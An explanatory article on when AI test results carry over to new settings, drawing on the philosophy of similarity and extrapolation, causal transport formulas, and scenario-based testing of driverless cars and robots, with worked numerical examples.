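# Generalising AI Test Results to Similar Settings: How Similarity Between Scenarios Is Judged

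## What does it mean for a test result to carry over to another setting?

Somebody usually tests an AI system before people rely on it. The test covers particular conditions, such as certain streets, patients or questions in a certain month, and most later use happens under different ones. A test result carries over to another setting when the finding still holds there. Anyone who deploys the system because of the test is assuming that it does.

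A lot can depend on whether test results carry over to another setting. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their vehicles drive at least as well as a competent human. No manufacturer can test on every road its customers will use, so it must rely on the results carrying over to other roads. The rules also require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform after deployment, which would have little point if trials were enough to establish how they would perform everywhere.

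### Settings, scenarios and domains

A setting is the conditions in which people test or use a system: the task, the surroundings, the users, the tools and the time. Some of these conditions are less visible when the system is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's configuration, any auxiliary tools, the limit on how much text or how many queries it may use, and whether the evaluator reaches it through a bare programming interface or a finished assistant. On that view, a model with a web-search tool and the same model without one are in different settings, even if the questions are identical.

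A scenario is one described course of events within a setting, such as a pedestrian crossing in fog or a customer disputing a bill. The target setting is the one somebody wants to draw a conclusion about, usually real-world use.

Engineers who build automated vehicles also use the term "operational design domain". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body's vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day and whether particular road features are present. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from a standards association in the car industry, gives two examples. The domain may be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists for a slow passenger shuttle, or four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions only for a system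 that takes over driving on motorways.

The design domain describes the conditions a vehicle is intended for, but customers may use it in others. A related entry by BSI (2023) therefore defines a "target operational domain", the real-world conditions that a vehicle may meet once deployed, some of which may lie outside the design domain. If a company sells the dry-motorway system in a rainy country, rain is part of the target domain but not the design domain. A condition can also be in the design domain without anyone having tested the system in it. Explicit limits like these are less common outside driving. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) urges regulators to require them, covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that connects the tests to those limits.

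External validity, a term from the social sciences, is the degree to which a study's findings hold for "different populations, settings, and times" (*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Internal validity is whether the study got the right answer about its own conditions. A study can be internally valid and still be a poor guide to other settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials that give AI tools to some people and withhold them from others, explains that this problem is more pressing for AI than for many other subjects because the systems change quickly, their users differ a great deal, and the conditions of study are often far from those of use. It advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, task and model, and stating explicitly for whom and for what the finding should hold.

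A philosopher of measurement would call the claim "this test has external validity" incomplete until it names the setting the result is meant to carry over to. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers score their models. The same score may be good evidence about further questions written to the same template but weak evidence about open-ended professional work. This difference is easy to miss when both settings share a label. Because a benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a law firm performs "legal tasks", it looks as though the score must transfer.

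### Test everything, or test some and generalise

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) wrote *Trustworthy Autonomy* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. They see two basic options for testing a system. Testers can run every scenario in its operational space, meaning the range of situations it can be expected to encounter, or they can run some and generalise to the rest.

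The first option would take too long. If only ten features of a street mattered to a driving system (light, rain, traffic, road surface and so on) and each could take only five values, there would be 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each one for a minute would take more than eighteen years, and real streets have many more than ten features, most of which vary continuously.

Testing a system in the town or hospital where it will work narrows the gap between test and use, and is probably the best single thing to do where possible. But the setting also includes time, so the results of a March test on the town's own streets still have to apply in November. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* lists some of the ways the link between evaluation and use can break as time passes: the population changes, a policy changes, or people start to measure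 things differently.

That leaves the second option, which Porter and colleagues describe as making informed inferences about performance in situations that nobody has tested. The quality of those inferences depends on how well the testers understand what makes the system's behaviour change. Aircraft engineers, for example, know enough aerodynamics to fly an aeroplane near the edges of its safe range of speeds and altitudes, then infer that it is safe between those points and will fail beyond them. They don't need to fly every combination in between.

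Testers seldom have a theory of decision-making systems comparable to aerodynamics, which applies to the next aircraft as much as to the last one. Two AI systems may reach their decisions in entirely different ways. Porter and colleagues compare a pressure-triggered landmine with a sentinel robot that does much the same job by shooting at enemies who come too close. Everybody understands what sets off the mine and can infer without a trial that it will not distinguish a soldier from a child. But until testers know how the robot picks out a target and judges distance, they have little basis for predicting what it will do under conditions they have not tried. The less they understand, the closer new conditions must be to the tested ones for them to generalise safely, and the more data they need for the same confidence. "Valid generalization is not possible without a model", Porter and colleagues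 write, where a model is an account, formal or informal, of the factors that drive the outcome.

### Slow robots or fast ones?

The problem shows up early in robotics because robots work in physical places, and no two places are quite alike. In *Toward generalization of experimental results for autonomous robots*, Amigoni, Luperto and Schiaffonati (2017) claimed that a robot's performance in one test setting gives little information about how it would perform in others. They attributed much of this to the test settings used in current research, which their survey found to represent other places poorly.

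Viola Schiaffonati later gave the difficulty a concrete form. The example in Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, is a hypothetical one. Gas has leaked in a building and people may be trapped inside. A team of mobile robots must explore the damaged building and send back a map with the victims' positions, so that human rescuers can go straight to them. The robots come in two configurations:

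- With long-range sensors they can communicate over longer distances, but they move very slowly.
- With short-range sensors they have a more limited range, but they move faster.

Schiaffonati argues that nobody can say which robots the rescuers should send until the robots are in the building, because no framework exists for predicting it. One might guess that long open halls would favour the long-range sensors and that many small rooms would favour speed. But suppose a laboratory had tried both configurations in a warehouse and the slow robots had done better. Whether that result would carry over to a collapsed office block depends on whether the slow robots did better because of the open floor or because of something the office block also has, and the result alone does not show which.

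Schiaffonati argues that designers find it very hard to predict performance even in settings that differ only slightly from the tested ones. For example, a robot may have to get from one point to another around obstacles that its designers never explicitly modelled. When it meets round obstacles in a real room, its behaviour becomes almost impossible to predict, because it may misjudge an obstacle, slip while steering around it, or carry out a planned movement badly.

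The sources differ in emphasis, and the difference affects what to do next. If badly chosen test settings are the main problem, choosing better ones should fix a good part of it. In the 2022 paper, the uncertainty is partly inherent in unpredictable surroundings, and Schiaffonati's remedy is to learn by trying the machine out in the real environment, in what the paper calls explorative experiments. Porter and colleagues would look inside the machine instead. The building example can't settle which approach is best because it is only a thought experiment. The claim that "no framework exists" was also slightly overstated, since Schiaffonati mentions early methods for predicting a robot's score in a place where it has not yet operated.

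### The same test, new data, another town

People often confuse whether a result carries over with two easier questions, partly because the terms overlap. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) notes that external validity is sometimes called reproducibility or replicability, terms that many researchers use for something else.

A vision system looks for pedestrians in street images. It is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. Its engineers test it on 1,000 images from one town, 900 of them clear and 100 foggy. It gets 855 of the clear images right and 60 of the foggy ones, 915 in all, and the engineers report an accuracy of 91.5%:

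0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If they run the same 1,000 images through the same system and get 915 again, they have repeated the test. Repetition guards against flukes and slips. *Improving Repeatability of Experiments by Automatic Evaluation of SLAM Algorithms* (Amigoni and Castelli, 2018), which covers robots that map a place while locating themselves in it, calls for several trials so that a result is systematic and not due to chance. Other researchers may also repeat the work, with the original code and data or with their own. None of this shows how well the system would do in the second town, and a flawed test can give the same wrong result every time it is repeated.

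Suppose next that the engineers collect 1,000 fresh images in the same town, in the same way and with the same share of fog. The system should again get about 915 right. In machine learning this is the usual meaning of "generalisation": good performance on data that the system has not seen before. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what justifies the step. Write f for the system, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for the correct answer, and ℓ for a rule that scores each mistake, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error on n test images is the average

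R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

which in the example is 8.5%. What the engineers would like to know is the expected error on a new image from the same source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Measured accuracy is a good estimate of true accuracy if the test images are independent of the system (for instance, nobody trained it on them), are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers implies that measured accuracy approaches true accuracy as the number of images grows. With 1,000 images, the measured accuracy should be within about two percentage points of the true accuracy 95% of the time.

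That guarantee requires "one fixed distribution", a condition that is harder to meet than it looks. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in how the pictures had been collected. Yet the models kept the same ranking, so whether the result carried over depends on whether one means the ranking or the accuracy figures.

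A foggier town breaks the condition because it is a different source of images, however many extra photographs are taken in the first town. Freiesleben and Zezulka call inferences to other distributions and other tasks extrapolation, and they ask for separate evidence to support them. Researchers seem to have given extrapolation less attention than repetition. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour in the field and found that about 45% dealt mainly with repeating a result in some way, while only 4% dealt mainly with whether a method still works on new or different data.

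The engineers can conclude very little about the foggier town from the 91.5% figure alone. A system that was right 91.5% of the time in both kinds of weather would have earned the same score, but it would do just as well in the second town, while the engineers' system would do worse. Reynolds makes the general point that an average can erase the differences needed for a later inference. The separate figures, 95% and 60%, are more useful because the engineers can reweight them once they know how often the second town has fog. But that works only if fog there affects the system in the same way as fog in the first town. Thin morning haze and a sea mist at night are both called fog, and the engineers have tested only whichever kind happened to be in their hundred images.

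## What makes two scenarios similar in the way that matters?

People who apply a test result to a new setting usually say that the new setting is similar to the tested one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the word "similar" adds almost no information to such a claim. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and tried to show that attempts to define it in general terms fail.

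Sharing at least one property is too weak a test of similarity, because any two things have some property in common, and sharing every property is too strict, because no two things do. The natural fallback is to count shared properties. On this view, a foggy morning is more like a foggy evening than like a clear noon because the two foggy scenarios share more properties.

Goodman replies that the counts are always equal. He treats a property as a class of things, so being foggy means belonging to the class of foggy scenarios. If only those three scenarios existed, the foggy morning and the foggy evening would share two classes: the class of just those two, and the class of all three. The foggy morning and the clear noon would also share two, the class of just that pair and the class of all three. In a universe of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty classes. With ten scenarios,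 every pair shares 256 of 1,023.

This is a bit of a trick, because it gives an arbitrary grouping like "this foggy morning and that clear noon" the same standing as "foggy". Most people would want to count only the important properties. Goodman accepts that this is closer to the point, but objects that importance changes with who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Similarly, suppose one glass holds water, a second holds colourless hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person needs to group the first with the third.

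Saying how two things are alike removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant. "These streets are similar in that both have kerbs" adds no information to "both streets have kerbs". So instead of claiming that two settings are similar, a tester can list the features they share, which lets other people ask whether those are the right features.

The same difficulty affects experiments and predictions. Two runs of an experiment always differ in something, even if only the date, so Goodman holds that judging whether the second run repeats the first requires at least part of a theory about which differences matter. Any new data point lies on some curve that also passes through all the earlier ones, so the principle that "the future will be like the past" does not rule out any prediction.

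In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti argues that data alone cannot settle which rule a machine learning developer should use. Suppose a developer wants a rule for telling French bulldogs from Boston terriers by measurements such as height and weight. Many rules will make equally few mistakes on the dogs already measured but classify the next dog differently. Which rule the developer ends up with therefore also depends on other choices, such as how to prepare the data and which kinds of rule to allow.

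### Where the respects come from

Many psychological theories of learning and memory rely on similarity, so they were in trouble if Goodman was right. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) replied in *Respects for Similarity* that the respects do vary, but in an orderly way that researchers can study. In one experiment they review, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much less alike when given no context than when the context was pets. In another, novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by the underlying principle. Even infants of 10 to 12 months judged what counts as a container by overall appearance only until they had some experience of how a bottom helps to hold things in, and then judged by the bottom.

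To judge whether two scenarios are similar, a tester needs both a purpose and knowledge of how things work. The purpose determines which outcome matters. For example, two streets might match for a test of whether a car keeps to its lane but not for a test of whether it spots pedestrians. Causal knowledge is needed to identify which features of the street affect that outcome. Once a tester has stated both the outcome and these features, "these scenarios are similar" means that they agree in every feature that affects the outcome, and that claim could be false. Even with a numerical distance between scenarios, somebody has to decide which features to measure and how much weight to give each.

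People agree fairly well when they rate how similar things are. Medin and colleagues describe how a critic might argue that this agreement partly reflects what people have in common, since the raters and the researchers who design the experiments may naturally pick out the same features. An AI system may pick out different ones. The features that matter are those that drive the system's behaviour, and a person looking at the same street may never notice them.

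### The kerb and the cliff

In many places the ground rises at the edge of a road, with a kerb, a pavement or a bank of earth. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous car trained and tested in such places. The car may learn to find the edge of the road by detecting the rise. Its test results would look excellent, because the rise and the edge coincide on every road in the test. But if the car came to a road that ends at a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise, it would detect no edge and drive off.

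The car may be detecting where the road surface stops, or it may be detecting a rise in the ground. Both explanations fit all the test results and predict the same behaviour on every road with a kerb, so testing another thousand such roads would make the measured success rate more precise but would not help to show which is right. A scenario with only one of the two features would help, such as a road with a flat edge, or a speed bump, which a car that looks for rises might mistake for the edge. Neither is hard to set up, but a tester has to suspect that the rise matters, and most people see a kerb as simply part of what the edge of a road looks like.

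Testing the model on held-back data, as is usual in machine learning, would not catch the problem either, because the roads in that data have kerbs too. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky warn that current models learn patterns that predict very well but are likely to exist only in the training data and the accompanying test data.

Testers often worry about "discontinuities", meaning large changes in a system's behaviour at points they have not tested. According to Porter and colleagues, people in American defence testing tend to look for points where performance goes from good to bad. They think testers should look instead for behaviour that nobody predicted, good or bad. In their view, a car that detects road edges by looking for a rise does the same thing at a cliff as everywhere else, and the mistake is in the testers' account of how it behaves. Surprisingly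 good performance also shows that the account is wrong, and it should reduce confidence in every inference based on it. Bad behaviour is easier to manage when people can predict it. For example, owners who know that the car misses edges without kerbs can keep it off cliff roads.

Aircraft testers can largely rely on aerodynamics to identify which conditions matter. Most of their uncertainty comes from sources such as imprecise instruments and unrecorded conditions, which statisticians have good methods for handling. Testers of a black-box system cannot follow its inner workings. They might vary the light, rain and traffic over hundreds of runs without knowing whether any of these affects the system's decisions, or whether the decisions depend on something else that changed at the same time. A confidence interval calculated from those runs covers the scatter in the results but not the chance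 that the testers varied the wrong things.

### Finding out what drives the decisions

Porter and colleagues propose obtaining a decision model, an account of which features of a situation cause the system to act as it does, and then checking it. The model can be incomplete as long as it predicts the system's behaviour well enough for the purpose. A soldier deciding whether to use a robot today may need a simpler model than a tester who wants to extrapolate from trial results.

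How testers get a decision model depends on how the system is built. If programmers wrote explicit rules, testers can read them. A large neural network consists of numbers that a human reader can't interpret, so testers have to work from its behaviour. They feed it many inputs, record the outputs and map which parts of the input affected the output, for example which regions of a picture most influenced the label.

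Some systems fall in between because they consist of separate modules. Porter and colleagues sketch an image recogniser in which the first module turns pixels into edges, the second turns edges into corners, the third builds shapes from the corners, and the last recognises objects from the arrangement of shapes. Each module may be a neural network, but a person can understand what passes from one to the next, so testers can give the second module made-up edges and check that it finds the right corners. They then test longer and longer chains, because an error in one module can grow in later ones.

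The next step is a quick plausibility check. If a car finds the edge of the road by the painted lines, an expert can tell without a trial that it will fail on gravel. If its buyers will often drive on gravel, the developers should redesign it before anyone pays for more testing.

A decision model that passes this check must still match what the system does. Testers derive predictions from the model and compare them with the system's behaviour (verification), then repeat the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions, from simulation to live trials (validation). They should choose trials that could prove the model wrong. If two rival models predict the same result for a trial, such as one more road with a kerb, running it does little to show which model is right. When the system behaves unexpectedly, the testers revise the model and try again, unless the cause was a fault such as a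 broken sensor.

This roadmap is hard to follow. Mapping inputs to outputs takes large amounts of realistic data, which the developers also want for training. Recorded data are fine for a system that only labels its inputs, but much less useful for a drone that would have flown round an unclear object to get a better view, because the recording contains only the original camera's view.

A simulator would let the drone move, but it leaves out much of the real world. To check that it includes everything important, testers need to know which features matter to the system, which is what they hoped to learn from the simulator. If a driving simulator has a kerb on every road, thousands of simulated journeys will miss the same problem that the real test missed.

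Some of the obstacles are commercial. Porter and colleagues had met developers who refused to explain how their systems made decisions, or to let testers attach instruments, in order to protect their algorithms. A system that its makers understand can therefore be a black box to its testers. Porter and colleagues want the US Defense Department to secure rights to the decision software and the data it produces, though they expect developers to resist.

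Developers also can't simply go back to explicit rules. Systems made entirely of readable rules typically perform worse than neural networks on the tasks people build them for, and a long enough list of rules is hard for anyone to reason about.

When Porter and colleagues wrote in 2020, linking a network's internal activity to recognisable features of an image was extremely labour-intensive and gave mixed results. Their estimate of the effort is probably out of date, because methods for looking inside neural networks have improved since. The check they proposed still seems right, though. A description of what happens inside a network is useful as a decision model only if it predicts what the system will do in scenarios that weren't used to produce the description.

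### The extrapolator's circle

Even if the testers know which features matter to the system, they also have to know something about the target setting, and they may seem to need so much information about it that testing elsewhere would be pointless. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Critics of animal research have made a version of this argument. Scientists give a suspected poison to rats because giving it to people would be wrong. To be sure that rats are a good guide, they would have to know that the poison works the same way in people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats.

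*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes a case in which X causes Z and Z causes Y in the population that researchers have studied. To decide whether X also causes Y in the target population, they might check whether X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But if both hold, they know that X causes Y in the target from information about the target alone.

The vision system from the previous section was right on 60% of foggy images in the first town. The obvious way to find out whether fog affects it to the same degree in a second town is to run it on foggy images from there and count the mistakes. This direct test makes the foggy images from the first town unnecessary.

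One way to avoid the circle is to assume that results carry over unless there is some reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, an essay on Steel's book, Trott points out that this oddly makes extrapolation easier to justify the less people know about the target, because they will know of fewer differences.

Spelda and Stritecky find circular reasoning in machine learning as well. A good score on held-back data justifies using a model in a new setting only if someone has already inferred that the setting is sufficiently like those data. Statistical learning theory supports that inference only under conditions like the fixed distribution described earlier, and those conditions are in doubt when the environment is changing.

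Their answer is to stop trying to show that any method will be reliable. They borrow a procedure from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, which keeps a record of how well several candidate methods have predicted so far and gives more weight to the successful ones. After n rounds with m methods, its success rate is below that of the best method by at most

1.78 × √(ln m / n)

With four methods, that is about 21 percentage points after 100 rounds and about 2 points after 10,000. The guarantee holds however the environment changes, but it only compares the procedure with the methods it draws on. If all four miss the cliff, so will the procedure. The procedure also needs a long record of successes and failures in different settings, which a company that has yet to deploy its first system doesn't have.

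Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. Researchers should learn the mechanism in the system they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. Steel calls this comparative process tracing.

The main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People with more exposure to it had more liver cancer, but as Khosrowi explains, hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer, was also common among them. So the question was whether people are more like rats or mice. Trott recounts how scientists compared the way the three species metabolise the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Evidence of later DNA damage,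 partly from human cells in the laboratory, also suggested that rats were the better guide to humans. Scientists could make this comparison without following the whole process from poison to tumour in a human being.

If any difference early in the process would have to show up at some later stage, researchers can look at the later stage and skip the earlier ones.

Khosrowi doubts that the method works for many questions in public policy. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison and some had fallen ill, so the question was whether the exposure had caused the illness. A government considering smaller school classes has neither the smaller classes nor their results to examine. Khosrowi argues that in such cases the quantitative data economists prefer cannot show that the two populations are similar enough, and suggests that economists may also need qualitative evidence.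 Testing an AI system before deployment is usually like the school case, while investigating an accident is more like the aflatoxin case.

AI testers have a big advantage over people who study rats because they can run the same system on material from both places. The stages inside the system stay the same, so any difference must come from the material. With the modular image recogniser, testers could collect foggy images from the second town, without working out the correct answers, and compare the edges the first module finds in them with those it found in the first town's fog. If the edges are equally clear and have the same kinds of gaps, the later modules are receiving the same kind of material, and the 60% figure should roughly hold, as long as the scenes also contain a similar mix of people and objects. If the edges are much fainter, 60% is probably too high. Either way, the testers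 learn something without counting mistakes in the second town, so this is a way out of the circle.

Similarity is much harder to judge with one large network. Testers can record the values at every layer, but images from another town will change thousands of them, and most of the changes may be harmless. They could compare the final outputs instead, since every effect has to pass through those. But if the system reports half as many pedestrians in the second town's fog as in the first's, it may be missing people, or people there may stay at home when it is foggy. The only sure way to tell is to check the images one by one, which amounts to running the full test.

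Steel acknowledges that comparative process tracing works only if researchers correctly identify the points where important differences are likely to arise. The car's testers would have had to compare the height of the ground at the edge of different roads, and they would have had no reason to do so unless they already suspected what the car was detecting. Steel's method therefore seems to require at least part of a decision model before researchers can apply it to an opaque system.

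### Reweighting by condition

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can carry a causal result from one population to another and what adjustments they need to make. In the simplest case, the only thing they need to learn about the target is how often each condition occurs there. The transport formula for this case is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

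Here y is the outcome, x is what people do, and z is a condition such as the weather. The expression do(x) means somebody deliberately brings x about, as in an experiment. P stands for probabilities in the tested setting and P\* for those in the target. The formula multiplies the test result under each condition by how often that condition occurs in the target, then adds up the products.

For the vision system, x is running the system on an image, y is a correct answer and z is either clear weather or fog. If the second town has fog on half its days, and its cameras take as many pictures on foggy days as on clear ones, the first town's 95% for clear weather and 60% for fog give an expected accuracy of

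0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

This is 14 points below the 91.5% that the engineers measured in the first town, and it is less certain. The 60% came from only 100 foggy images, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way. Fog now counts for half of the total instead of a tenth, so the margin on the overall figure grows from about 2 points to about 5.

The calculation is valid only if, within each kind of weather, the two towns do not differ in any way that affects the outcome. In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, researchers draw a diagram of the causes and mark every factor that may work differently in the two settings. The diagram shows whether adjusting for a given set of conditions is enough, but researchers draw it from what they already know or assume, and the formula will not reveal a difference they left out.

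Economists use a similar kind of reweighting, and Khosrowi explains what it can miss by distinguishing three ways in which settings can differ. The conditions may be more or less common, a condition may have a stronger or weaker effect, or the causes may be connected differently. Reweighting deals only with how common the conditions are. To see this in the example, write the accuracy in a town as

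accuracy = 95% − g × W

where W is the share of foggy images and g is the number of percentage points that the system loses in fog. In the first town W was 0.1 and g was 35, which gives 91.5%. The engineers changed W to 0.5 for the second town but left g at 35.

Now suppose that fog in the second town is mostly thick sea mist, in which the system is right only 40% of the time. Then g is 55, and the accuracy is

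95% − 55% × 0.5 = 67.5%

The forecast of 77.5% is ten points too high. If the weather records in both towns simply list "fog", the engineers couldn't detect this error from the data or the calculation.

A difference in how the causes are connected can be worse. Perhaps the mist leaves salt on the camera lenses, so the pictures stay blurred after the weather has cleared, and the figure of 95% is wrong as well. Khosrowi describes a case in which extra lessons might improve pupils' results in one place but lower them in another, because classmates there look down on anyone who needs help and those who take the lessons lose confidence. An economist who took the benefit from the first place and adjusted only for how many pupils have extra lessons would predict that results in the second place would improve, when they would actually decline.

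The engineers could split fog into haze and mist and reweight for each separately, but they would have to realise that the difference matters and have test results for both. If they have never photographed sea mist, they have no accuracy figure to multiply by its frequency. Similarly, a map may show exactly how many roads run along cliffs, but reweighting also requires the car's success rate on those roads, which nobody has measured.

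If the engineers can run a small test in the second town, they should probably use foggy images. If the system gets 40 out of 100 right, they can combine that with the 95% from the first town to get an estimate of 67.5%. This follows Steel's advice to examine the target where a difference is likely and use the existing results for the rest. They would still be assuming that clear days are alike in the two towns, and salt on the lenses would be enough to make that assumption false.

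## How do engineers choose the settings in which they test?

Engineers who run a small extra test on foggy images, because the two towns probably differ in fog, are making a decision about test design. They usually have to make such decisions before they have any results. In the standard procedure that Porter and colleagues describe, testers list the system's uses, choose the outcomes to measure, identify the conditions that might change those outcomes, and pick test points from which they can infer how the system will do elsewhere. In their view, AI doesn't change these steps, but it makes some of the usual techniques for carrying them out less effective.

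### Uses, outcomes and conditions

To list the uses, engineers break each job into tasks and ask which decisions the system makes in each one. Porter and colleagues give the example of a machine that clears a minefield. It has to pick a path, tell mines from other objects and disarm the mines. If a human decides whether to disarm each mine, tests of the machine's decisions should concentrate on how it picks a path and recognises mines.

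The right outcome to measure depends on the kind of decision the system makes. When a system only chooses its next action towards a goal that somebody else has set, recording how often it reaches the goal is usually enough, such as how often a missile hits its target. When a system has to recognise objects, testers also need to compare its labels with what was really there. A mine-clearing machine might cross a field safely because it mistook every rock for a mine and went round it, and only checking its labels against what was in the ground would reveal the error.

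The conditions worth varying include those that change the right decision and those that make it harder to reach. At a crossing, a red light changes what a car should do, while low sun behind the light makes it harder for the car to tell that the light is red. People who know the task can list conditions like the red light, but only people who know the system can list those like the low sun. Porter and colleagues want both groups involved, together with analysts, and they expect that some conditions will be found only through experiments. For example, people might well not have listed the rise in the ground at the edge of a road.

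### How far apart can the test points be?

Braking distance is a good example of something testers can measure at a few widely spaced points. If a car's brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it stops from speed v in v²/16 metres. That is 6.25 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second, and 25 metres from 20. An engineer who draws a straight line between those two results will predict 15.6 metres from a speed of 15, about a metre and a half more than the true figure of 14.1.

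For any smooth curve, the error of such a straight-line guess is at most

M × h² / 8

where h is the gap between the test points and M is the fastest rate at which the slope of the curve changes. Halving the gap cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The engineer doesn't need to know the exact curve, but does need some reason to think that M is small, and for braking, physics supplies one.

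Suppose the car switches from a short-range camera to a long-range one between 14 and 16 metres per second, and sometimes loses track of pedestrians while it switches. Tests at 10 and 20 would go perfectly, and a straight line between those results would give a perfect result at 15. A jump has no finite M, so the formula no longer limits the error. To be sure of testing in the faulty band, testers would need points no more than 2 metres per second apart. That is practical for one factor, but if a failure occupies a tenth of the range of each of five factors, a grid fine enough to be sure of hitting it needs 10⁵, or 100,000, points.

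Robotics researchers have started to let software choose the next test. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) describes a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict the results of tests not yet run, and picks the experiments that should provide the most information for the time and effort they take. A "policy" is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements.

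*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way to check such methods. The researchers ran a robot arm at every point of the design that it could reach, which took about a minute per point. They then replayed the recorded results to compare active selection with random selection. These results gave them a true answer to check both methods against, but only for the factors they varied. They kept the lighting constant, for example, so neither method could have found a failure that depends on it.

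### Four levels of description

To test a car against "a pedestrian in fog", an engineer has to turn the phrase into something that a simulator can run. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set out four levels at which driving engineers describe scenarios:

- A functional scenario is in ordinary language: a pedestrian crosses in front of the car in fog.
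- An abstract scenario puts the same description into a form that a computer can read, often with an agreed vocabulary for roads, people and how they relate.
- A logical scenario gives a range for each variable. The car might travel at 5 to 15 metres per second and the pedestrian at 0.5 to 2, with visibility of 30 to 200 metres.
- A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as 12 metres per second, 1.4 metres per second and 60 metres.

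The simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and each logical scenario contains an unlimited number of them. "The car passed the fog scenario" may therefore mean that it passed once, at one speed and one visibility, or hundreds of times across the ranges of both. To report how much of a logical scenario they have covered, engineers usually divide the ranges into bands, which Zhao and colleagues note is arbitrary for continuous quantities. If one band runs from 30 to 100 metres of visibility, a single test at 90 metres counts as covering it, even though a car may cope easily at 90 metres and badly at 35.

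Scenarios come from experts, recorded traffic, or algorithms that search for difficult situations. Engineers also increasingly use generative AI. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 studies of this approach and found that generative AI was good at producing the kinds of scenario testers asked for. One common weakness was trouble with things that were scarce in its training data. This is a problem because recorded traffic is also least likely to contain rare situations.

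### Looking for failures or sampling real use

Testers with a large supply of scenarios can run the ones most likely to make the system fail, or they can draw scenarios at random from the operational profile, a probability distribution that gives how often each kind occurs in real use. Driving a car for many ordinary miles amounts to random sampling, because everyday traffic produces scenarios at their natural frequencies. The car industry largely resists relying on such driving because serious failures are so rare that proving safety this way would take millions or billions of miles.

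Zhao and colleagues argue that neither deliberately searching for failures nor testing under ordinary use is always the better way to make a system safer, partly because some faults cause failures far more often than others. They cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a thousand of these prevents only as many failures as fixing a single 5-year bug, and ordinary use is likely to expose the 5-year bug first.

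A bug that appears on average once in 5,000 years of operation can still matter. A fleet of 100,000 cars in constant use builds up 100,000 years of operation every year, so the bug would appear about 20 times a year, which is serious if someone dies each time. But a bug with the same consequences that appears once in 5 years of operation would appear about 20,000 times a year.

Zhao and colleagues back up the argument with a simple model, adapted from earlier work on software. Suppose a car has one fault, which makes it fail in a share q of the scenarios it meets in real use. Testers run t scenarios drawn from the operational profile and repair the fault if they see it. The chance that they miss it is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate afterwards is

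q × (1 − q)ᵗ

Other testers divide the same domain into n logical scenarios and run t/n tests in each, however common or rare each one is. If the fault affects only one logical scenario, and a test there reveals it with probability d, the expected failure rate afterwards is

q × (1 − d)^(t/n)

To put numbers in, take 1,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios, so that the even spread gives each logical scenario 10 tests. The fault might lie in a rare logical scenario or in a common one:

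| Where the fault lies | Share of real use | Failures within it (d) | Failures overall (q) | Chance that 1,000 random tests find it | Chance that an even spread finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare logical scenario | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% | 18% | 89% |
| Common logical scenario | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 98% | 18% |

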